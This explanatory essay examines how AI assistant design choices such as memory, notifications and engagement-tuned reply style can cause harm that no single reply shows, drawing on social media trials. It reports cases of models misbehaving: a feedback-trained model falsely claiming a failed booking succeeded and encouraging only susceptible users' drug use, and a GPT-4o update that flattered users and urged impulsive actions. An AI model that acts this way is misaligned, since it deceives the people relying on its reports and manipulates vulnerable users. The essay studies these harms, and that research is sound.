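# Measuring harms from the design of AI assistants when no single reply is objectionable

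## How a product can do harm when every reply is acceptable

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to reply to whatever a person types or says. ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose assistants, while companion products use the same technology mainly to provide a friend, partner or character to talk to. Researchers and companies test the safety of these products largely by looking at replies. A tester asks the model a question, and a person or a second model decides whether the answer breaks a rule. These tests catch instructions for building a weapon or encouragement to self-harm, but they are much worse at catching harm from how a product behaves over weeks.

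In an invented example, a woman of 24 moves to a new city for work and starts using an assistant for about twenty minutes each evening. In the first week she describes an argument with her flatmate. The assistant acknowledges that she is hurt, offers a plausible interpretation of what the flatmate did, and ends by asking whether she would like to rehearse what to say tomorrow. In the second week a colleague sends her a curt email. The product has stored the earlier conversation, so the reply likens the colleague to the flatmate. On Thursday she gets a phone notification asking how the meeting went. In the third week she turns down a dinner invitation and tells the assistant, which replies that wanting a quiet night is reasonable. By the fourth week she is talking to the assistant for two hours a night, has not answered messages from two friends, and has it check her work emails before she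 sends them.

A reviewer who read any one of those replies on its own would approve it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a user keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and avoids prohibited content, but over many sessions the assistant keeps validating the same account and adapts to the explanations the user accepts. The paper offers the case as an illustration of a risk, not as evidence that every system behaves this way. The invented month is also only an illustration. It shows what is meant by interaction harm, which is harm that builds up over repeated exchanges and that nobody can locate in any one reply.

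Real conversations sometimes fall just short of that definition. In a case from *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), an exhausted user asked Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google model, whether it understood them better than their sister did. The model at first distinguished its responses from human understanding. When the user pressed the point, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation", though it still said that it lacked human empathy. That reply could have passed a test of whether the model admits its limits, but a careful reader can point to the objectionable sentence in it, whereas the invented month has no such sentence.

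### The parts of a product and who sets them

The model is only one part of the product the woman was using. A design choice is a decision about how a product behaves for all users or a group of them. Most of the parts below reflect several design choices.

| Part | What it does | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Writes the text of each reply | The developer, through training |
| Hidden instructions (the system prompt) | Steer the model from the start of every conversation | The company that runs the app |
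| Memory | Stores information about the user for later conversations | The company builds it and picks the default; users can often switch it off |
| Persona | Gives the assistant a stable name, character and manner | The company, or in some products the user |
| Reply style | Fixes how long, warm or agreeable replies tend to be, and how they end | The company, through training and hidden instructions; users can adjust some of it |
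| Notifications | Reach the user when the app is closed | The company; users can usually mute them |
| Interface | Covers buttons, voices, animation and the speed at which text appears | The company |

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec, the company's public document on intended behaviour, covers "the model, not the entire product", and lists memory and custom instructions among the product's other layers. A model could therefore comply fully with the Spec inside a product whose notifications do harm. The Spec does commit OpenAI to optimising replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", but this leaves open how anyone outside the company would tell beneficial from non-beneficial time.

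Two of these layers, personalisation and personality, are easy to confuse. In *Concepts in AI Governance*, Berrick and Gray (2025) define personalisation as adaptation to one user's history and preferences, and personality as the human-like traits that every user meets. Meta's assistant personalises when it remembers that a user is vegan, while the animated expressions in Microsoft Copilot's voice chats are part of its personality. Berrick and Gray think companies build personalisation mainly because users want it, but add that companies also know it can lengthen sessions and raise engagement.

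The hidden instructions show how quickly a design choice can change. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the company's website and mobile apps give these instructions to its model Claude at the start of every conversation. The June 2026 version for Claude Fable 5, in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) (a Russian page with the prompt in English), told Claude never to ask a person to keep talking and to avoid asking more than one question per reply. The September version for the next model, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), has neither instruction, but it keeps a rule against trying to draw another turn from a user who wants to stop. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the two versions and guesses that the lines on continued engagement may have been dropped because they caused abrupt endings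 or reduced use and retention. Training may also have made them unnecessary, so the deletion alone doesn't show that the newer model asks people to stay more often.

Outsiders see only some of these instructions. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about a tool that the published prompt no longer mentions. The model described further blocks of instructions that are not in the published text, including notes on the memory system. A model's account of its own context is weaker evidence than a company document, but this account fits OpenAI's description of a product in layers.

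### What a test of single replies leaves out

Output-level evaluation judges each reply separately against a standard. It takes few resources, is repeatable, and gives the developer a specific text to fix when it finds a failure. In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that it has three shortcomings for assessing interaction harms.

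Static tests fix the input and inspect the output, whereas in real use each reply affects what the person writes next. Some behaviour, such as a model expressing human-like desires, appears only after several turns. Replacing an automated scorer with human raters does not help if the raters still see one reply at a time. Li and colleagues point out that a longer transcript does not help either if the assessor labels only the final answer.

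These tests also assume that all users are alike. Researchers or paid crowdworkers usually write the test prompts, and the results are taken to apply to everyone. But people differ in expertise and state of mind, and models respond to those differences. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work in which whether models refused dangerous requests depended on who the user appeared to be. The reply about the quiet night in would do no harm to someone with a full social life, but for the woman in the example it meant another evening alone.

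The remaining shortcoming is a lack of construct validity, which means that the test does not measure what it claims to measure. An evaluator can tell whether a reply is illegal or toxic by classifying its text, but not whether replies make people dependent or distort their decisions, because a passage can contain manipulative language and influence nobody. To detect those effects, the evaluator also has to measure people's beliefs, decisions, mood and reliance on the product.

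This objection is the hardest of the three to resolve by improving the tests. Newer test suites score whole conversations, and developers can vary the users they test with, but neither step shows what happened to a person. Ibrahim and colleagues would still keep output tests. Once an experiment with people has linked a pattern of replies to an effect, evaluators can go back to looking for that pattern, which is far cheaper than running another experiment.

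### Why reply style counts as design

Memory and notifications are plainly features. Reply style is less obviously one because it consists only of outputs. An output-level evaluation should in principle cover it, but may miss harm that comes from how often a kind of reply occurs.

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) separates instance harm, which a single output causes, from distributional harm, which is visible only across many outputs. A slur is an instance harm. The sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless, but a model that makes doctors male far more often than not has a bias that no single sentence shows. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) notes that Sparrow, an early dialogue model trained on explicit rules, could obey its rule against stereotypes perfectly and still rarely mention women when a user asked about notable scientists.

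An offer to continue tomorrow works the same way. One such offer is a courtesy, but if eight in ten replies end with one, that rate is a property of the product, and the company influences it for all users through training and the system prompt. (Whether the law should treat it as design or as speech is disputed.) Interaction harm adds to the older idea because it also depends on how the replies are distributed among users. Receiving a thousand closing questions is a different experience from receiving one, even if the total across all users is the same.

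Some evidence links certain kinds of reply to longer use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports a regression on the logs of people who often had very long exchanges with chatbots. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was after other messages, adjusting for how far along the conversation already was. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and a person already absorbed in a conversation is more likely both to draw out a declaration of love and to keep talking, so a designer cannot infer from these figures what would happen if the declarations stopped.

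### The quantity to measure

What the designer needs is a comparison with the same product minus the feature:

*effect of a feature = average outcome with the feature on − average outcome with the feature off*

The woman in the example might have withdrawn from her friends that month anyway. Nobody can observe her both with and without the assistant's memory, but an evaluator can compare the averages of two groups of people, one with the memory and one without it.

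Feature ablation means comparing two versions of a product that differ only in whether one feature is switched on. A randomised trial does this with people, assigning them to the two versions by chance. The groups then differ at the start only by luck, so the evaluator can attribute any larger difference afterwards to the feature. An automated judge is a language model that scores replies or whole conversations against written criteria. Evaluators can use one to check that the two versions behave differently. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), for example, instructs its judge to look for cliffhangers, remarks that make the user feel guilty for having been away, and prompts to come back and report. Evaluators can also run both versions on simulated users, which are language models that play people, but these have no wellbeing to measure.

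*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also recommends that researchers treat the model as an intervention and measure its effects on people, instead of giving the model psychological tests. It notes that participants in such trials drop out over the weeks, that volunteers are not typical, and that people may talk differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations.

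The formula's condition "all else held equal" is hard to meet because features depend on one another. The notification about Thursday's meeting needed memory, so switching memory off would have changed the notifications too, and a test of memory in a product without notifications might find a smaller effect. This is one reason Li and colleagues advise testing the configuration that people actually use. The average effect can also hide harm to some users. If 90 users in 100 gain one point on a wellbeing scale and the other ten lose nine points each, the average effect is zero. An evaluator who suspects that some group is vulnerable should name it before the trial starts, because searching many subgroups afterwards will usually turn up a difference by chance.

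### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user has a 0.20 probability of leaving the conversation after each turn (one user message and one reply). The company then adds a closing hook to the end of each reply, a short question or offer that is not objectionable in itself, and the probability falls to 0.15.

If the probability of leaving is the same after every turn, call it *p*, the chance of reaching a second turn is 1 − *p*, of reaching a third (1 − *p*)², and so on. Adding up these chances, with 1 for the first turn, gives the mean length of a conversation:

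*1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p*

Without the hook, the mean conversation length is 1/0.20, or 5 turns. With it, the mean is 1/0.15, or about 6.7 turns, an increase of a third. The share of conversations that go past ten turns rises proportionally more, from about 11% to 20%, and the share that go past twenty more than triples, from 1.2% to 3.9%.

At any single turn, the hook changes what one user in twenty does, and a reviewer reading transcripts could not tell which user that was. But a randomised comparison could detect the effect fairly easily. Even if it recorded only whether each user left after the first turn, a comparison with about 900 users in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

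Actual leaving rates vary widely between products. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) includes data from compar:IA, a site where visitors compare the answers of different models. Users there continued after the second to sixth turns about 51% of the time, so the probability of leaving was near 0.49. If that probability were constant, a hook that lowered it by the same five points would lengthen the mean conversation only from about 2.0 to 2.3 turns, or 11%. The same hook therefore lengthens conversations most in products where people already stay longest, and companion products are the obvious candidates.

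### Longer use is not itself harm

The example doesn't show that anyone was worse off. The extra 1.7 turns might be a follow-up question that clears up a misunderstanding about a medicine, or they might be chatter that keeps someone from going to bed. Li and colleagues insist that evaluators test whether a course of use makes a specific bad outcome more likely, and that they name that outcome in advance. They also warn against treating changes in the system's behaviour, in how people use it and in people's lives as one measurement.

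Four outcomes need separate measures. Time spent is recorded in the product's logs, so it is the easiest of the four to collect and the one a company is most likely to have already. Wellbeing covers mood, loneliness and satisfaction with life, and researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires. Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot for comfort and feeling distress when it is unavailable, and researchers measure this with questionnaires too. Judgement is how well people reason and decide, including whether they still weigh alternatives and can turn down advice.

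These can move in different directions for the same person. The woman in the example might truthfully report a better mood after every session while becoming more dependent and less willing to send an email on her own. A feature could also reduce time spent and still do harm, for instance by settling a decision so fast that the user never thinks about it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* includes a similar case, in which a model helped a user deliberate both before and after it argued for one of the choices on the user's behalf. A log of session lengths would not show this, and the user might well report being satisfied on a mood questionnaire.

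## What experiments on social media showed about design features

Social media researchers have worked on a similar problem for years. Moderators can remove a post that breaks a rule, but many complaints about Facebook, Instagram or X (formerly Twitter) concern how long people stay and how they feel afterwards, which no single post explains. Some researchers have paid people to stop using a platform. Others have kept people on the platform and changed how it selects and orders posts, which comes closer to testing the design separately from the content.

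### Paying people to leave

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, asked 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They paid $102 to a random subset of the 61% who named less than that amount to deactivate, and the rest of that 61% kept using Facebook as usual.

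Leaving Facebook freed an hour a day for the average person. People spent more time with friends and family and watching television alone, and less time on other online activities. Their subjective wellbeing, an index that includes happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, improved by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Allcott and colleagues put this at 25–40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as individual therapy. People who left also knew less about the news.

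The prices people named are harder to reconcile with the idea that Facebook harms its users. The median user wanted $100 to give it up for four weeks, and after a month without it people still asked for large sums, though up to 14% less than before. Yet about 80% of those who had left agreed that leaving had been good for them, and several weeks later they were using the Facebook app 22% less than the comparison group. The experiment doesn't show whether questionnaire answers or prices better reflect a person's interests.

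Meta then took part in a much larger trial before the 2020 presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, enrolled 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered just over a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest, the control group, were offered $25 to stay off for one week. Compared with the control group, the six-week group improved on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the number of outcomes in the study. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change was equivalent to about 3.8% of people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". In the same trial, Allcott, Gentzkow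 and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, found little or no effect on political views.

Phone logs from part of the sample help explain why the effects were small. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it but put all of that time into other apps. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total app use fell by only about nine minutes. The Instagram trial therefore compared Instagram with other phone apps, and provides little evidence about the effects of time away from screens.

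Deactivation also removes the whole product at once. A person who leaves Facebook loses the ranking system, family photographs and the news. If their mood improves, the trial can't show which loss was responsible, so a company couldn't use the result to decide which feature to change.

### Habit and self-control

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran a more targeted experiment on why people use these apps as much as they do. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers defined addiction as a combination of two forces, which they modeled and then measured separately.

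Habit formation means that use today raises the demand for use later. If *x* is the amount of use in a period and *s* the stock of past use that a person carries into it, the stock develops as

*s*ₜ₊₁ = ρ(*s*ₜ + *x*ₜ)

where ρ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much carries over. A larger stock makes further use more attractive. The other force is a self-control problem, which means using more in the moment than one would have chosen in advance. A person planning next week values the use at *u*(*x*), but when the week comes acts as if it were worth *u*(*x*) + γ*x*. The extra term is temptation, and if γ is zero, people do what they planned.

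To test for habit formation, the researchers paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use during a three-week period. Use fell by 56 minutes a day (39%) during those weeks, and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This is evidence of habit formation, because without it use should have returned to the comparison group's level once the payments stopped and both groups had the same incentive.

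To identify self-control problems, the researchers gave a separately randomised group an optional tool for setting daily limits on each app, with changes taking effect the next day. Someone who expects to follow their own plans has no reason to lock themselves out of an app, so voluntary use of the limits is evidence that people expect to be tempted. Over 12 weeks the tool lowered use by 22 minutes a day (16%), and 78% of the group set limits that constrained their use and kept using the limits into the final weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

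Participants were only partly aware of their own behaviour. Those with neither treatment underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, even after being reminded of their recent use. People due to receive the payment heard about it three weeks early and correctly predicted that its effect would last. Someone who took habit fully into account would have begun cutting down in advance, but they hardly did.

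Allcott and colleagues used these results in the model to estimate that self-control problems cause 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. This is more than twice the 22-minute effect of the limits, because extra use today also strengthens the habit. The two figures are consistent if each extra minute of daily use eventually adds about 0.54 of a minute through habit, since 22/(1 − 0.54) is roughly 48. The 31% depends on assumptions about the form of demand and the decay of habit, whereas the falls of 56 and 22 minutes come directly from the randomised comparison.

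Individuals also varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later account of the same experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Wellbeing changed much less than use, rising by 0.09 standard deviations with the payment and by a statistically insignificant 0.04 with the limits, mostly because people could concentrate better. The researchers value the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, but stress that people can use a product more than they would like and still gain a lot from it overall.

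### How maximising use can lower welfare

*Digital Addiction* measured how people use apps as they are, but companies keep changing their apps in response to what people do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how this can go wrong even if a company wants only to make its users happy. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have wanted more, or may have hoped someone would move the bowl.

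In their model, a user looks at one post after another and has two sets of preferences. The user decides whether to open the app based on considered preferences, and according to these would prefer to leave once the posts are no longer worth the time. The user's impulsive preferences concern only the post on the screen, and whenever a post appeals to them, the user moves on to the next one without deciding to.

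Let *v* be the average value of a post while the user is still interested, and *W* the value of spending that time elsewhere. After each post, the considered interest continues with probability *q*, and the post triggers the impulse to go on with probability *p*. The user then sees 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average before having had enough, followed by *p*/(1 − *p*) more on impulse. These extra posts bring nothing and still cost *W* each, so:

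*posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)*

*welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)*

If welfare would be negative, the user stays away and sees no posts. The table uses invented numbers, with *v* = 1.4 and *W* = 1.

| Version of the feed | *q* | *p* | Posts seen | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Posts that stay interesting for longer | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| More tempting posts | 4/5 | 1/2 | 6 | 1.0 |
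| Still more tempting posts | 4/5 | 13/20 | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| Even more tempting posts | 4/5 | 7/10 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the company tests the second and third versions against the original. Use rises by a fifth in both tests, so a company that treats use as a sign of benefit would launch either version. But the more interesting posts raise welfare from 2.0 to 2.4, while the more tempting ones halve it. If the company makes posts still more tempting, sessions get longer until the user abruptly stops opening the app.

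A tempting post can still be valuable to the user. If the third version also raised the value of each post from 1.4 to 1.8, welfare would be 5 × 0.8 − 1 = 3, higher than in the original, and a rule against tempting posts would leave this user worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that a company cannot tell which of these situations it is in from session length alone.

Return visits look like a better measure, since in the model people decide whether to open the app based on their considered preferences. The after-effects of the payment in *Digital Addiction* weaken that inference, because past use can itself bring people back, which the model leaves out.

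### What people engage with and what they say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's ranking system for such a gap between behaviour and considered preference. The system ranked tweets by how likely the user was to reply, share, linger or otherwise engage. In February 2023, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the system would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Each user then rated both sets in random order. Because users had chosen the accounts in the comparison set themselves, the researchers could attribute differences between the sets to the ranking.

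The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the ranked ones slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but lower when the tweets were political (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had already found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. The ranking therefore increased engagement even though users said they wanted its political tweets less.

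The researchers also re-sorted the collected tweets by what each user said they wanted. This reduced anger and partisanship considerably, but mainly by removing tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Users' considered preferences can also be one-sided, so a feed based on them may satisfy users without reducing political hostility.

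The audit collected responses about individual tweets at one point in time. It could show that the ranking changes the mix of posts, which is not visible in any single tweet, but not how months of seeing that mix affect a person.

### Changing the feed for weeks or months

Several longer trials have changed what people see. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. As summarized in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), those users engaged less and saw substantially different political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

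Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching off a feed algorithm might not undo its effects. In the summer of 2023, they paid X users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, randomly assigned, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among users who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among users who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect on their views.

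The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them and seeing their posts after it was turned off, which could explain the asymmetry. Some of the asymmetry may also reflect differences between the groups, because only 24% of participants had chosen the chronological feed beforehand, and they may differ from people who kept the default. Still, the result is a reason for caution about feature ablation, because a trial that removes a feature from existing users can miss lasting effects that introducing it had on them.

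Other researchers have altered feeds without the platform's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. They used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. Seeing more of these posts increased sadness and anger immediately.

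A much longer trial found smaller changes. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 people in the analysis. Changes included moving constructive posts up and adding news from credible sources. Taken together, the alternative feeds reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less divisive feed does not necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform.

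Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found an effect on wellbeing. Their results are compatible with a short-lived rise in anger after certain posts, because a questionnaire given weeks later doesn't measure that. The browser extension in the six-month trial also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones.

### Features tested one at a time

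A ranking system combines many design choices, and the evidence on narrower choices is uneven. The 2020 collaboration with Meta also tested feeds with fewer reshared posts, fewer posts from like-minded sources, and no political advertisements. Stray and colleagues describe the effects of all these changes on political attitudes as null. We can infer little from these results about sleep, mood or overuse, which are the usual complaints about infinite scroll (a feed that loads more posts without end) and autoplay (the next video starting by itself).

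The SMART Act, a 2019 US Senate bill, would have banned infinite scroll and autoplay and set a default limit of 30 minutes of social media a day. None of the trials above switched infinite scroll, autoplay or visible like counts on and off, so their results cannot show how much any of the three contributes. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the effect of autoplay depends on the posts it delivers, much as automatically refilling a bowl does more harm with chips than with salad. An autoplay trial on a lecture site might therefore predict little about the effect of autoplay on a site for short comic videos.

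Allcott and colleagues (2026) define a feature as addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment, and as merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. Both kinds lengthen sessions, so to tell them apart, an experimenter could randomise autoplay, record the time spent, and then let people who have used each setting choose one for the following month. A trial of like counts would also need another outcome measure, because a count could make someone feel unpopular without keeping them online longer.

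*Digital Addiction* varied one small feature, which was how soon people could extend a limit they had set. Some could extend it at once, others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and others could not extend it at all. The reasoning behind the delay is that temptation may fade within minutes, and people who still want to continue can then do so. People can immediately override the limits built into most phones, and Allcott and colleagues regard the right amount of friction as an open question.

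### Small averages and the dispute over adolescents

Much of the public argument concerns teenagers. Psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2023 that social media is a major cause of a mental illness epidemic among teenage girls. Candice Odgers, who also studies adolescents, asked in the title of a 2024 *Nature* commentary whether social media was really behind such an epidemic. Australia has since barred under-16s from major platforms, and in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing their platforms.

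Those who see serious harm can point to the timing and to some studies. A measure of psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. In the 2020 deactivation trial, Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Instagram benefited women of that age most, by 0.111 standard deviations, while the estimates for the other groups were less than half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that Facebook's gradual arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 lowered an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Adolescents may also form habits more easily than adults and be less aware of their own self-control problems.

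Sceptics can answer that the averages are small and much of the evidence is weak. The 226 studies in a 2022 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues were all correlational. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard correlational methods to their own participants, the estimates differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. Pooling many such studies makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Seven earlier trials of giving up social media for at least a week found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, and the much larger 2020 trial found about half that or less. The result for young women came from a subgroup analysis that was not preregistered, and people over 35 benefited most from giving up Facebook. Young people may also gain more from social media, particularly those who find others like themselves only online.

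A small average effect can hide serious harm to a minority. A trial would find an average improvement of 0.06 standard deviations if one user in ten improved by 0.6 and the rest did not change. Researchers can compare groups such as young women, but they cannot separate out people who are vulnerable for a reason the study did not record.

Quitting social media alone can also affect a person differently from quitting along with everyone else. A teenager who quits alone may miss invitations that her friends arrange on the app, so her trial result could be poor even if her whole class would be better off without it. Work by Bursztyn and colleagues, which Allcott and colleagues discuss, found that social media appears beneficial when users are considered in isolation but harmful once its effects on non-users are counted. The Wait Until 8th pledge tries to address this problem by having American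 parents agree to delay giving their children smartphones, and it takes effect only when ten families in a school year have signed. Studies of school phone restrictions come closer to testing a collective change, and several have found improvements in wellbeing or academic performance, though a phone ban covers far more than social media.

The deactivation trials suggest that adults like those who took part are unlikely to benefit much, on average, from individually giving up social media for a few weeks. The 2020 trial and *Digital Addiction* enrolled nobody under 18, so we can only guess whether the effects on a 13-year-old girl would be larger or smaller than their averages. Allcott and colleagues consider it unclear whether no use at all is better for young people than unregulated use.

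### What carries over to AI assistants

The methods of these experiments apply to AI assistants more readily than their numerical results do. An evaluator could pay people to use a companion product less for three weeks and then see whether their use stays down, or offer a tool for limiting use and see who adopts it. Either test would reveal more about habit and self-control than a log of hours does. The asymmetry found on X probably has a counterpart in assistants. If an assistant's memory has led someone to rely on the assistant for advice, switching the memory off may not return them to their old way of making decisions, so a trial with new users could produce different results from one with existing users.

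Detecting small effects also requires large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, a simple two-group comparison needs about 4,400 people per group. With 175 per group, it can reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 or more, five times the Facebook result. If a trial of an AI companion that size finds no effect, it therefore hasn't shown that the product is harmless.

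It is much less certain that the effects would be the same size for assistants. A feed selects from existing posts, most of them written for many readers, so its ranking can be no more tempting than the posts available. An assistant writes each reply for one person and can respond to what that person just said. Kleinberg and colleagues imagined a host who could engineer each chip to maximise how many the guest eats, and a model trained to prolong conversations is more like that host than a feed is. An assistant could equally use the same flexibility to help someone finish sooner.

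Network effects should matter less for a private assistant, because a user who stops using it does not miss conversations that friends are having on it. A trial that randomises individuals may therefore better estimate the effect of changing the product for everyone, although a user who withdraws from friends can still affect them.

A comparison condition is harder to choose for an AI assistant than for a social media feed. Researchers studying Twitter could compare engagement ranking with the existing chronological feed, which showed the latest posts from the accounts a user followed without predicting what would hold that user's attention. AI assistants have no such ready-made alternative, so researchers have to decide how warm, long and agreeable the comparison assistant's replies should be, and the measured effect depends on that decision.

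## Reply styles shaped by engagement

Makers of AI assistants often don't write down what style the replies should have. A company may have no rule that replies should flatter the user or end on a question, and still ship a model that does both because earlier users rated such replies highly or kept typing after them. Engagement optimisation means training or adjusting a product to increase use, such as messages sent, session length or return visits. The company turns users' behaviour into a score that favours some replies over others, then uses an A/B test, a randomised comparison of product versions, to decide whether to ship the new version.

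### From a user's next message to a shipped style

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is an early and unusually frank account by the company behind Chai, a companion app, of how it selected replies for engagement. Using 50 million partial conversations from the app, the company labelled a chatbot reply 1 if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages, and 0 otherwise, so nobody had to read or rate the replies. It then trained a small language model, known as a reward model, to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it. Whenever a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

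Suppose a user writes that work was awful today. Three of the four drafts offer only sympathy, while the fourth also asks "What did your manager say then?" If past users tended to answer questions like that, the app sends the draft with the question. The app therefore asks more questions than the underlying chatbot, although nobody at the company decided that it should.

Irvine and colleagues found in tests on live users that conversations became up to 70% longer. They also ran a 30-day trial on new users, comparing a chatbot using each of three reward models with the same chatbot without one.

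| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies by predicting whether people would continue lengthened conversations the most and increased return visits the least. Avoiding replies that people would have regenerated brought back about twice as many extra users but hardly lengthened conversations. A company that judges replies by session length will therefore end up with a different style from one that judges them by return visits. The trial did not measure users' mood, dependence or judgement.

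### What a model can learn from ratings

Chai's method left the chatbot unchanged and only chose among its drafts. A company can also retrain the model to write high-scoring replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, a safety-trained model, Llama 3 8B, talked to the users, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model towards the replies that users liked, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

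Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give a thumbs-down if the assistant admitted the failure, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users with problems such as a drug habit described their temptation to a chatbot therapist, and some gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them to give in. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their profiles and encouraged them, while giving everyone else proper advice.

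A model has less opportunity to tailor its replies to individual paid raters than to individual users. It usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A conversation with a user can contain clues about that person, and the model can use them to adapt its replies.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish the model trained with 2% susceptible users from the original. Mixing safety examples into the training data, even as three quarters of it, improved test scores but did little to stop the harmful encouragement. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant instead learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

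These results show what such training can produce, but give little evidence of how often it happens in products. Williams and colleagues decided which simulated users would reward bad advice, and the conversations lasted one or two turns. A reviewer would also object to a single reply that encouraged drug use. The tests missed such replies because their prompts did not resemble the users whom the model had learned to treat differently. The question about the weather in New York is closer to interaction harm, since it looks ordinary unless the reviewer knows that the booking has failed.

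### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A related problem affected real users a few months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions to please them.

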